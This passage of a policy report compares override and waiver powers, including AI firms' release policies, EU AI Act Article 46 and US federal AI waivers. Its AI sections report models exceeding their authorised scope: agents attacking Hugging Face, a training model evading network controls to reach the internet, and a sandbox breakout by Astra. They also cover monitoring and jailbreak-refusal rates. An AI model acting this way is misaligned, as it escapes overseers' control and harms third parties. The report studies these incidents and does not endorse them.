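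The motives for Anthropic's smaller amendments are hard to judge. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the delay had produced better tests and that the longer interval would avoid rushed ones. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. It revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before launching Claude Mythos 5.

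The timing of the amendments is a reason for suspicion, but companies also often discover a rule's flaws when they are about to apply it. Some amendments made the policy stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The record shows that the company can easily change its rules just before it has to apply them, but not that it changed them to launch a particular model.

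In April 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of dangers its framework covers, saying that the risk did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society. OpenAI still prohibits political manipulation under other policies, but the SAG can no longer cite a model's ability to manipulate voters as a ground for objecting under the framework.

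### The conditions on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, the strictest level of its framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed that threshold. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For example, it had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

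For a Critical model, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the document in August. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* at the end of September that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

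OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The attack did not involve Astra. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August after introducing new security requirements. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

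The order of these announcements matters because the duty to halt applies once a model reaches the Critical level. When OpenAI had only failed to rule this out, it could still decide how much work to stop. By the time it formally found that the model had reached that level, it had also concluded that it had the necessary protections. The company may have handled the uncertainty responsibly, but the date of a technical finding can determine whether a rule ever takes effect, without anyone asking for an exception.

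OpenAI imposed two kinds of condition on the release:

- **Protection against misuse.** Astra had to resist people who wanted help with cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Protection against the model itself.** Monitoring had to detect and stop unauthorised actions. In tests that tempted the models to attack nearby systems instead of solving their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did.

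These are large improvements, but the figures come from OpenAI's own tests. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model's training still failed to stop about one forbidden request in 12, so blocking those requests depended on the other layers of protection.

OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. This had a commercial cost, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. But it released the rest of the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after its first warning. The outcome looks like a compromise between commercial and safety concerns, although OpenAI would say the safeguards had simply become good enough.

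*Path to Astra* does not mention the SAG, the chief executive or the board's committee. It attributes its conclusions to OpenAI as a whole, so readers cannot tell whether the SAG recommended the release, asked for more time or was divided.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. At the end of September it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had specifically praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its limits.

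OpenAI held back a more advanced product despite a planned launch and strong competitors, which counts against the claim that commercial interest always wins. It also accepted another delay around that time. On 20 September a model in training had got around the company's network controls and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has acknowledged that pausing hurt it competitively and complained that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

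But the case is weaker evidence of what happens when safety and profit really conflict. A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product for businesses that want to give it access to their files and accounts, so shelving it may have made commercial sense too. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, which made it easier to delay the successor. After the Hugging Face attack, regulators and politicians were watching the company closely, and another incident could have been very expensive.

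It is also unclear whether anyone had to overrule anyone else. The SAG may have objected to the launch and persuaded the chief executive, or the executives may have reached the same conclusion from the test results. Either way, the chief executive did not have to choose between a firm objection from the SAG and a launch he still wanted.

### Objections that stay private

OpenAI does not publish its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations alongside the chief executive's decisions on them. Such a record would be the strongest evidence about these policies. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether executives listen to the group or its members have learned not to object.

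If a safety review never takes place, there is also no objection to overrule. In late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Neither company had published its policy yet, and the board had no chance to object. The public learned of this only much later, from former insiders and journalists.

Even a state government has had trouble finding out what happens inside OpenAI. In November 2026, California sued the company and its nonprofit over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and went ahead with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more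 than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and would continue to share information with the attorney general. A trial could bring out internal documents showing who objected to the experiments and what happened to their objections.

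That same month, OpenAI gave four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. They will assess how the models behave and whether the safeguards work, not whether the chief executive follows the SAG's advice. But if an evaluator published a serious warning about a model and OpenAI released it anyway, outsiders could compare the objection with the decision, which is rarely possible.

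## Waivers in European and US rules on deploying AI

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own release policies and can change them. A police force, hospital or government agency that wants to use AI may have to follow rules that somebody else wrote, but those rules have exceptions too. Three such exceptions are Article 46 of the European Union's AI Act and clauses in a White House budget office memorandum and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

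These waivers let somebody go ahead before a review is complete, or without one, whereas the German minister overrules an authority that has already reviewed a merger and blocked it. With a waiver, there may therefore never be a refusal to compare with the decision to grant it.

### Article 46 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements for matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers often do this themselves, but in other cases they need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products.

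Article 46 lets a country's market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, allow a specific system into use before the assessment is finished. The permission applies only in that country and requires a justified request. The text in activeMind.legal's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* also requires exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. Saving jobs, which Sigmar Gabriel accepted as a ground in the Edeka case, is not on the list, though a government could interpret key industrial assets quite broadly.

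The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment, which it must do "without undue delay". Article 46 sets no maximum number of days, so the authorisation could last a long time if the assessment is slow.

The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The exception therefore lets a provider finish proving compliance later, but does not excuse it from complying. The authority has to decide quickly, and probably from an incomplete file, that the system complies, which is what the assessment is supposed to establish.

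Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before getting permission if there is an urgent public-security reason, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to somebody's life or physical safety. They must then request permission during or after the use, without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced, although this may not undo much if officers have already acted on the results.

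Other governments and the European Commission can challenge an authorisation:

1. The national authority informs the Commission and the other member states, but may leave out sensitive operational data about police work.
2. They have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody does, the authorisation counts as justified.
3. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation breaks EU law or that the authority was wrong about the system's compliance, the Commission consults the country concerned and hears from the companies.
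4. The Commission decides. If it finds the authorisation unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it.

Unlike the American procedures, Article 46 gives an outside body, the Commission, the final decision on a disputed authorisation. But it does not suspend the authorisation during the dispute or set the Commission a deadline. Other governments may also have little reason to object to a system that operates only in another country.

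### Why there is no European record yet

The duties that Article 46 relaxes have not started. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028, a delay of a year, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

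The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. Article 46 is in the fifth, as Prighter's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* shows, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But providers have no reason to request an exception from an assessment they don't yet have to complete, so the lack of authorisations so far is not evidence that regulators are cautious.

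There may also be few cases in the first years after 2027, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells one unit of a model in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Until then, a provider with an older product can often rely on this exemption, which does not require an emergency or a regulator's consent.

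### The chief AI officer's waiver

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It does not cover intelligence agencies' safeguards or AI in national security systems. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

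Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback from users. An independent reviewer must check the impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system.

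The agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must make a written determination, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that meeting the requirement would do one of two things:

- increase the overall risk to safety or rights;
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The first ground is fairly narrow. An agency might use it if switching off a working flood-warning system for tests would endanger more people than leaving it on. The second ground is open-ended because the officer decides which operations are critical and how much of an obstacle is acceptable.

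Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, much as only the minister can use the public-interest power in Australian law. But the same memorandum makes this officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and directs agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". The agency head chooses the officer. An officer who refuses a waiver may therefore delay a project that the agency head wants and that the officer has a duty to encourage.

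The officer has to keep a central record of waivers, reassess them when conditions change significantly and certify every year that each is still valid. The officer must send the budget office the scope, justification and evidence for a waiver within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law and government policy allow, or state that it has no waivers. The budget office does not have to approve waivers, and a waiver can continue for as long as the officer keeps certifying it.

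### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

The Biden administration's version, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) of March 2024, had almost word for word the same waiver test. It also gave the decision to the chief AI officer and required annual certification, a report within 30 days and a public summary. The Trump administration therefore left the exception nearly unchanged, although it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster.

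It did change the rules to which the exception applies. For AI that affected people's rights, the 2024 memorandum also required agencies to notify people harmed by a decision and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. The 2025 minimum practices include neither duty. An agency that would have needed a waiver from them in 2024 no longer needs one, so even an accurate count of waivers could fall while protection weakened. However, Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks the new memorandum kept a significant number of the old practices, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

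### How many waivers have agencies granted?

There is no usable total of waivers. Agencies had to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by the end of September 2025, and FedScoop found roughly 20, which mostly describe how an agency would handle waivers. For example, the National Law Review reports that the National Archives will allow them only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination.

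Agencies' inventories of their AI systems are more informative. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April 2026 deadline and looked at the inventories they had updated. Most did not mention waivers, and a few listed waivers as an option without using them. FedScoop described one waiver in use, at the Energy Department. The table includes it along with other uses that agencies rated high-impact, currently or in the past, and that did not simply meet the requirements.

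| Agency | Use of AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Document search for "lessons learned" at Los Alamos | Chief AI officer waived the independent review |
| Energy | Two uses at Oak Ridge, including Microsoft's Copilot | Reclassified as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Records management | Reclassified as not high-impact |
| Veterans Affairs | Four uses | Returned to pre-deployment or retired |
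| State | One use, previously a pilot | Retired |
| NASA | Its only high-impact use | Kept, with the independent review unfinished |

The one known waiver may have been unnecessary, because the Energy Department did not classify the Los Alamos tool as high-impact. According to the inventory entry that FedScoop quotes, the officer waived the review and told the budget office, but the entry gives no reason for the waiver.

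Reclassifying systems as no longer high-impact was more common than granting waivers in this small sample. It also has a larger effect, because it removes all the safeguards, whereas a waiver removes only the one it names. Some of these reclassifications were probably correct, since an office assistant such as Copilot is not usually used to decide anyone's rights. Agencies must publish a summary when they decide that a use on the memorandum's list of presumed high-impact purposes is not high-impact, but an ordinary reclassification can appear only as a changed entry in a spreadsheet.

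NASA's case shows another way to avoid asking for a waiver. The agency told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. If missing a deadline has no consequences, an officer has little reason to sign a waiver and send the evidence to the budget office.

Several of the most important agencies had not published updated inventories when FedScoop reported, including the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and identify them by their biometric data. Without these inventories, the total numbers of high-impact systems and waivers are uncertain.

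Nobody can therefore calculate what share of safeguards officers waive, or whether that share has risen since 2024. Nor can anyone compare projects that an agency's leadership favoured with others, which would be the most direct test of whether waivers serve the people in charge. The visible number of waivers may be low because officers are strict, or because agencies comply, reclassify systems instead, or don't publish their waivers. Anex-Ries thinks waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach, but there is no reliable baseline for measuring an increase.

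### Autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Senior officials must approve some of these weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, according to War on the Rocks. Non-lethal systems and those that defend bases and ships from certain attacks do not need this extra review, on the reasoning that existing procedures are enough.

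The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", a clause that Breaking Defense (2023) found in both versions. A separate legal review is still required. The senior reviewers and the deputy secretary all belong to the same department, so neither the normal review nor the waiver involves an outside check.

Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole. There is a good argument for a waiver, because an army under attack by a new kind of drone may not be able to wait for several officials to review a countermeasure. But its wording does not specify how urgent the need must be, and a department preparing for war can nearly always describe a new weapon as urgently needed.

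The public record does not show whether a deputy secretary has used the waiver power. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not required any weapon to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that those that did had received waivers. In the first case no waiver would have been needed, while in the second waivers would have replaced the review in practice.

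The directive may have changed since. In a 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Tech Jacks Solutions put the deadline at about 3 September and reported an update, but could not establish whether this was the new revision or an earlier one. It is unclear whether a replacement is in force, or whether it would keep the waiver in the same form.

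### A triage system in an emergency

Suppose that in 2029 an explosion at a chemical plant sends hundreds of injured people to one hospital. A company offers software that ranks arriving patients by how urgently they need treatment. The software did well in early trials, but nobody has completed the required assessment.

In the European Union, emergency patient triage is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and software that guides treatment will usually be a medical device as well. Under the 2026 amendments, a system in both categories goes through the assessment in medical-device law, which normally requires a notified body for this kind of software. Article 46 of the AI Act then no longer applies, because its final paragraph allows such products only the exceptions in their own legislation. One of these, Article 59 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, lets a national authority authorise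 an unassessed device if using it is in the interest of public health or of patients' safety or health. The hospital must therefore get a regulator's consent before using the software on patients.

The result could be different for software that only ranks emergency calls, which might not be a medical device. The provider could then assess it without a notified body, since biometric systems are the only ones on the Act's list that may need one. The provider might do better to finish that assessment quickly than to seek a waiver under Article 46, which would involve a regulator that the ordinary procedure does not. If a civil protection authority ran the emergency line, it could, unlike a hospital, start using the software immediately and request permission afterwards.

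In the United States, M-25-21 would apply only if a federal agency ran the hospital. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs many. The memorandum presumes that AI used for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is high-impact, so the department would normally have to test the software and have an uninvolved employee review the impact assessment. Its chief AI officer could waive both steps that afternoon by determining in writing that they would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could instead certify a small, temporary pilot, which would have to follow the memorandum's minimum practices only where practicable. Patients should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible, but someone who arrived unconscious could not.

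Nobody outside the department would have to agree to the waiver, and the budget office might not hear of it for 30 days, by which time most of the patients would have been discharged. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could still provide an outside check, because M-25-21 leaves other laws in place and the chief AI officer could not waive any FDA approval that the software needed. The memorandum does not cover private hospitals, where the FDA's rules would be the main federal safeguard.

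The European hospital might wait hours for an answer, and if the software is better than overstretched nurses at spotting the worst injuries, patients could die in the meantime. The American hospital could start sooner, but it might find out only from its own patients that the software underestimates chemical burns. Continued monitoring would help catch such a mistake, but M-25-21 lets the officer waive that too.

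## How far each override drifted and which design features limited it

These two tables compare the design of the seven powers and how each has changed. Blank cells mark missing evidence.

| Power | Holder | Controller | Standard | Review | Publication | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's Expediency Council | The Council's members | Supreme Leader | Interest of the system | | | No deadline for deciding |
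| German ministerial permission | Economics minister | Chancellor | Economy-wide advantages or overriding public interest | Courts, mainly on procedure | Independent opinion; minister's reasons | Normally refused by default after six months |
| US Endangered Species Committee | Seven-vote committee; in effect the defence secretary on the security route | President | Four tests, or national security | Federal courts | Hearing and report, except on the security route | Gulf exemption has no end date |
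| Australian immigration minister | Minister | Prime minister | Public interest | Courts, on who decides | Reasons for grants only | None |
| US controls on AI models, June 2026 | Commerce secretary | President | National security | Courts, within narrow limits | None required | None |
| AI companies' release policies | Chief executive (OpenAI); executives (Anthropic) | Board | Sufficiently low risk, or low risk relative to rivals | Board; Anthropic's Trust in some cases | Test results and reasons, but not the advice of OpenAI's safety group | |
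| Waivers for deploying AI | National regulator (EU); chief AI officer or deputy defense secretary (US) | Agency head, for the chief AI officer | Listed emergencies (EU); impeded operations or urgent military need (US) | European Commission (EU) | Summaries from US civilian agencies | "Limited period" (EU); yearly certification (US civilian agencies) |

| Power | Frequency | Grounds | Subjects | Function |
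|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's Expediency Council | | Wider: conflict with general policies | Wider: from vetoed bills to new bills generally | Gained a veto beside its override |
| German ministerial permission | Lower since 1989 | Wider | No clear change | No clear change |
| US Endangered Species Committee | Three exemptions in 48 years | First use of national security in 2026 | From single projects to an industry | From weighing a refusal to heading off lawsuits |
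| Australian immigration minister | Up until 2003, much lower by 2021 | A fixed list for most referrals since 2025 | Some groups that once got their own visa category | Became a routine last stage |
| US controls on AI models, June 2026 | One stop order, one disclosed request | Arguably wider | From chips to the use of a model | Decided whether a product stayed on sale |
| AI companies' release policies | | From emergencies towards rivals' releases | | |
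| Waivers for deploying AI | | Almost unchanged (US civilian agencies) | Fewer duties left to waive (US civilian agencies) | |

### Wider reach, but rarely more use

Six of the seven powers widened in grounds, subjects or function. Only Australia's minister came to use an override much more often, and that increase later reversed. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate of use for the Expediency Council, the companies or the waivers. The evidence therefore supports the worry that such powers grow in scope more strongly than the worry that officials use them more often.

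Six out of seven also sounds worse than it is. New applications nearly always differ from old ones, so a holder who decides cases for decades will eventually accept something unfamiliar, and one such decision counts as widening. Narrowing leaves much less evidence, because a holder can quietly stop accepting an old ground.

Iran's Council changed the most, because it gained a veto while keeping its override. The Supreme Leader could grant that veto by decree and delegation, whereas a German minister who wanted to block mergers on public-interest grounds would need parliament to change the act. OpenAI's chief executive is closer to the Leader in this respect, because he decides on both releases and changes to the company's framework, subject to the board.

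Germany and the United States are the main exceptions to a pattern of steady growth. German ministers have granted ten permissions in more than 50 years, most of them early on, and no US defence secretary used the national-security route for 47 years. Part of the reason is that the Cartel Office and the US wildlife services rarely blocked anything. But most of the German companies whose mergers were prohibited never asked for permission, apparently because they did not think it worth trying.

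### The overrides that nobody studies

Overrides that stay small rarely lead to a parliamentary inquiry, a lawsuit or a book, so the ones with enough evidence to study tend to be those that grew. This can greatly bias estimates of how often overrides grow. Suppose that 20 out of 100 overrides grow, and that researchers study half of those 20 but only 5% of the other 80. They will have ten cases that grew and four that didn't, and may conclude that 71% of overrides grow when the true figure is 20%.

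Selection also affects the evidence about each power. The best Australian figures exist because allegations of favouritism led to a Senate inquiry in 2003, when interventions were at their highest recorded level. Someone who read only that inquiry's report would have thought the power was still growing. A scholar who examined the Endangered Species Committee in 2025 would have called it dormant, but a year later would have found the broadest exemption in its history. The German record is more reliable because it counts every application since 1973, including those that companies withdrew.

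A power can also be used more often because the caseload grows, even if its holder decides cases the same way as before. In proportional terms, the increase in refusals accounts for about 86% of the growth in Australian interventions between 1993–94 and 2002–03, but only a third of the growth after 1996–97. There is too little data on the other six powers for a similar calculation.

New grounds for an override may have the same innocent explanation. A German minister could not have cited the energy transition in 1974, and Congress passed the export-control law in 2018, before any company had a model like Mythos 5. Officials whose idea of the public interest stays the same will still accept new reasons as the world changes. This explains less in Iran, where the Council gained its supervisory role because the Leader delegated it, not because disputed bills surged.

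The best way to distinguish changes in how holders of an override power behave from changes in demand for overrides is to compare how they treat similar requests at different times. In Germany, for example, Sigmar Gabriel accepted saved jobs as a ground for an override in the Edeka case, while Peter Altmaier rejected that ground in Miba/Zollern, although the evidence in the two cases also differed.

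### Other routes to the same result

Eight design features might explain why some of these powers stayed small. They are listed from most to least supported by the evidence. With so few cases, the order is a judgement, and another case or two could change it.

Among the design features, the absence of a parallel route comes first, because a limit on one procedure achieves little if people can get the same result through another. President Trump got no exemptions through the Endangered Species Committee's ordinary procedure in 2025, but he got one in 18 days through the national-security route in 2026. He controlled the committee in both years, so the change of route probably explains much of the difference, although the war with Iran had also begun by the time of the exemption.

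Most of the other powers can also be bypassed. German hospitals no longer need ministerial permission if a state authority supports their merger, Australian ministers can grant visas under section 195A, and US agencies can reclassify an AI system instead of waiving its safeguards. Anthropic rewrote a pledge that it might otherwise have had to override.

The national-security route is also the main evidence against giving this feature too much weight, because it was available for 47 years before anyone used it. The designer of an override cannot close every alternative. Congress exempted the Tellico Dam by passing a law, which legislatures are supposed to be able to do. A more realistic aim is to ensure that the holder and the controller do not have a second, easier route of their own.

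### An independent opinion before the decision

If an expert body publishes its objections before the decision, the holder of the override has to overrule them in public, and applicants can see how hard their case will be to defend. The best evidence comes from Germany, where companies withdrew seven applications after the Monopolies Commission had advised against them. If ministers had decided those seven and approved them at their usual rate, nine in 15, they would have granted about 13 permissions by 2016 instead of nine.

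That estimate is probably too high. The withdrawn applications may have been the weakest ones, in which case the minister would have refused them anyway. The commission's advice also had much less effect on ministers who had made up their minds. They permitted E.ON/Ruhrgas, Edeka/Kaiser's Tengelmann and Miba/Zollern against its advice, and in the Edeka case its chair resigned without changing the outcome.

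Even so, publication seems to matter. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also gives advice before a decision, but the company does not promise to publish it, so a chief executive can reject the advice without public embarrassment.

### Court review

Courts have been fairly good at controlling who uses an override and how they use it. The High Court of Australia stopped officials from making a judgement that parliament had reserved for the minister, and the department later replaced its vague instructions with a list. In the spotted owl case, an American court objected to private contacts between the White House and committee members, and the Bureau of Land Management then dropped the timber sales.

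Courts have been less willing or able to decide whether an override was justified. The German court came closest with its provisional findings in the Edeka case, but the companies settled with their challengers before a final ruling. In the United States, the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models a week after a customer sued, and the district court in Washington dismissed the Gulf cases without deciding whether Pete Hegseth's finding was sound.

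Legislatures can weaken judicial review by limiting who may sue or what a judge may consider, as Germany did in 2017. A constitution may guarantee a minimum level of review. In July 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada considered a clause that restricted review under the federal Conflict of Interest Act. Lenczner Slaght's *A New Constitutional Guarantee of Judicial Review* (2026) describes the ruling as a landmark on the core of review that the constitution guarantees. Such a guarantee allows a challenger to bring a case, but it does not make judges more confident about weighing a decision's effect on jobs against its effect on prices.

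### Closed lists of grounds

A closed list limits an override to grounds chosen before anyone knows who will apply. The holder of the power then has to fit each case to the list or ask somebody to change it. Under Britain's Enterprise Act of 2002, for example, a minister can take a merger decision away from the competition authorities only on a public-interest ground that the act specifies. At first the main ground was national security, and Parliament added several concerning the media in 2003.

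In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Lloyds TSB agreed to buy HBOS, a large British bank close to collapse. Financial stability was not one of the public-interest grounds on which the Enterprise Act 2002 let a minister intervene in a merger, but the minister could add a ground provisionally, subject to parliament's approval. Parliament approved the addition in October. The Office of Fair Trading, which then reviewed mergers, thought the deal might substantially reduce competition in current accounts, mortgages and small-business banking. Peter Mandelson, the business secretary, cleared it anyway at the end of the month, without a full investigation.

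Britain's list was a weak barrier, since it grew within about five weeks to accommodate one deal, but the government had to name the new ground openly and win a vote on it. In Germany, by contrast, "energy supply" came to include investment in Russian gas fields without a change in the law. Britain's list has grown slowly since then. Parliament added public health emergencies in 2020 and moved national security to a separate act.

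In Canada, the legislatures that hold an override power cannot change the list of rights it applies to. Section 33 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. This power is broader than the overrides in the table because it protects a whole law instead of a single decision. But it covers only the rights listed in the clause, which include religious freedom and equality but not the right to vote and stand for election.

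Quebec used the clause in 2019 for Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers and some other public officials from wearing religious symbols at work. On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld most of the law, but all seven judges struck down a requirement that members of the provincial legislature keep their faces uncovered. According to Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the requirement violated democratic rights, which section 33 cannot override. Quebec could not add those rights to the clause by an ordinary vote, which is how the British government had added financial stability to its own override.

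How well a closed list limits an override depends largely on who can amend it. Australia's 2025 criteria for referring visa cases are detailed, but a minister can replace them with new instructions.

### Sunsets and Canada's notwithstanding clause

Under a sunset clause, an exception expires unless its supporters win another decision to keep it. Declarations under Canada's section 33 lapse after five years unless the legislature renews them. This limit ensures that an election takes place before any renewal, as the Quebec Court of Appeal noted in a 2024 ruling reported in CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*.

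The five-year limit on uses of Canada's notwithstanding clause has worked at least once. In 1988 Quebec used the clause to protect a law that required outdoor commercial signs to be in French only. When the five years were nearly over, the province replaced it with a milder law that allowed other languages alongside French and did not need the clause. International criticism contributed to the change, but the deadline forced the government to decide whether to defend the old law again.

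Quebec, by contrast, renewed its declaration for Bill 21 in 2024, and the next renewal is due in 2029. *Canada's Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec ban on religious symbols* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the current premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, welcomed the ruling as "a victory for secularism". A sunset clause does little to restrain a policy that voters like, and the people whose rights Bill 21 restricts are a minority of voters.

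Governments have also used the clause more often in recent years. CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reports that Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario have invoked it since 2019 for laws on transgender youth, strikes and political advertising by outside groups. Quebec also used it for a reform of its language law. The law professor Louis-Philippe Lampron told CTV News that governments had hesitated to use the clause for many years because they feared political damage, but used it more once somebody had broken the taboo. He also criticised François Legault, then Quebec's premier, for renaming the clause the "parliamentary sovereignty clause", which he thought made suspending rights seem less serious.

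This is the best evidence in any of these countries that each unpunished override makes the next one easier. It is not conclusive, because governments may also have had more laws they wanted to protect. In 2022 Ontario repealed a law against a strike by school staff after a public backlash, almost five years before its declaration would have lapsed. By that theory, the backlash should have discouraged other provinces, yet Alberta used the clause to end a teachers' strike in 2025. Restraint also varies between governments, and Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, says his government will never use the clause.

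The Supreme Court did not settle whether a legislature can keep renewing a declaration forever. The federal government had argued that repeated use amounts to "indirectly amending the Constitution", according to Castanet's *Ottawa urges Supreme Court to set limits*. Three judges agreed that the clause has substantive limits and cannot permanently extinguish a right. Another three, including Chief Justice Richard Wagner, held that a legislature only has to meet the formal requirements, and the seventh, Justice Martin, declined to decide. CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) attributes to the majority Wagner's view that an override needs no justification, but Torys counts only three votes for it.

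The court also held, by four votes to three, that judges may declare that a law violates Charter rights even while section 33 keeps it in force. The federal government had argued that such declarations would inform voters. Alberta replied that they would turn courts into interest groups competing for voters' attention. If judges issue them, a legislature will sometimes have to vote on renewing an override with an independent finding on record that the law violates rights, which could make the sunset more effective.

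The court made no such declaration about Bill 21, although most of the judges thought the law infringed Charter rights. Three judges refused to make one because they thought they lacked the power. Martin accepted that the power existed but thought a declaration unnecessary, because she would have struck down the ban on religious symbols under the Charter's guarantee of equality between men and women.

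Sunset clauses are weakest when whoever holds the power can renew the exception without anyone else's approval. Iran's Expediency Council set its drug law to expire after two years, but removed the expiry date after six months. An American chief AI officer can keep a waiver in force by certifying it every year, without facing an election or any similar check.

### Written reasons

Having to write down a reason should discourage holders from acting on one they would be ashamed to publish. Critics can also check the written reason, as members of parliament did with Altmaier's claim about the energy transition.

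But he had already granted permission by then. Written reasons seem to make drift easier to see more than they prevent it. German ministers have published their reasons throughout, yet the grounds they accept have widened. Hegseth also said openly that he wanted to remove a legal threat before it materialised. His explanation made it easier to see how far the Gulf exemption departed from earlier practice, but it did not prevent the departure.

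A duty to explain decisions exposes less if it covers only some of them, as in Australia, where ministers have to explain only the cases in which they help someone.

### Supermajorities and extra approvals

A supermajority rule should limit an override by requiring the consent of people who might disagree. In Iran, a two-thirds rule may have helped opponents delay the conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing. If so, it limited the override, but only by letting a minority keep the Guardian Council's veto in place.

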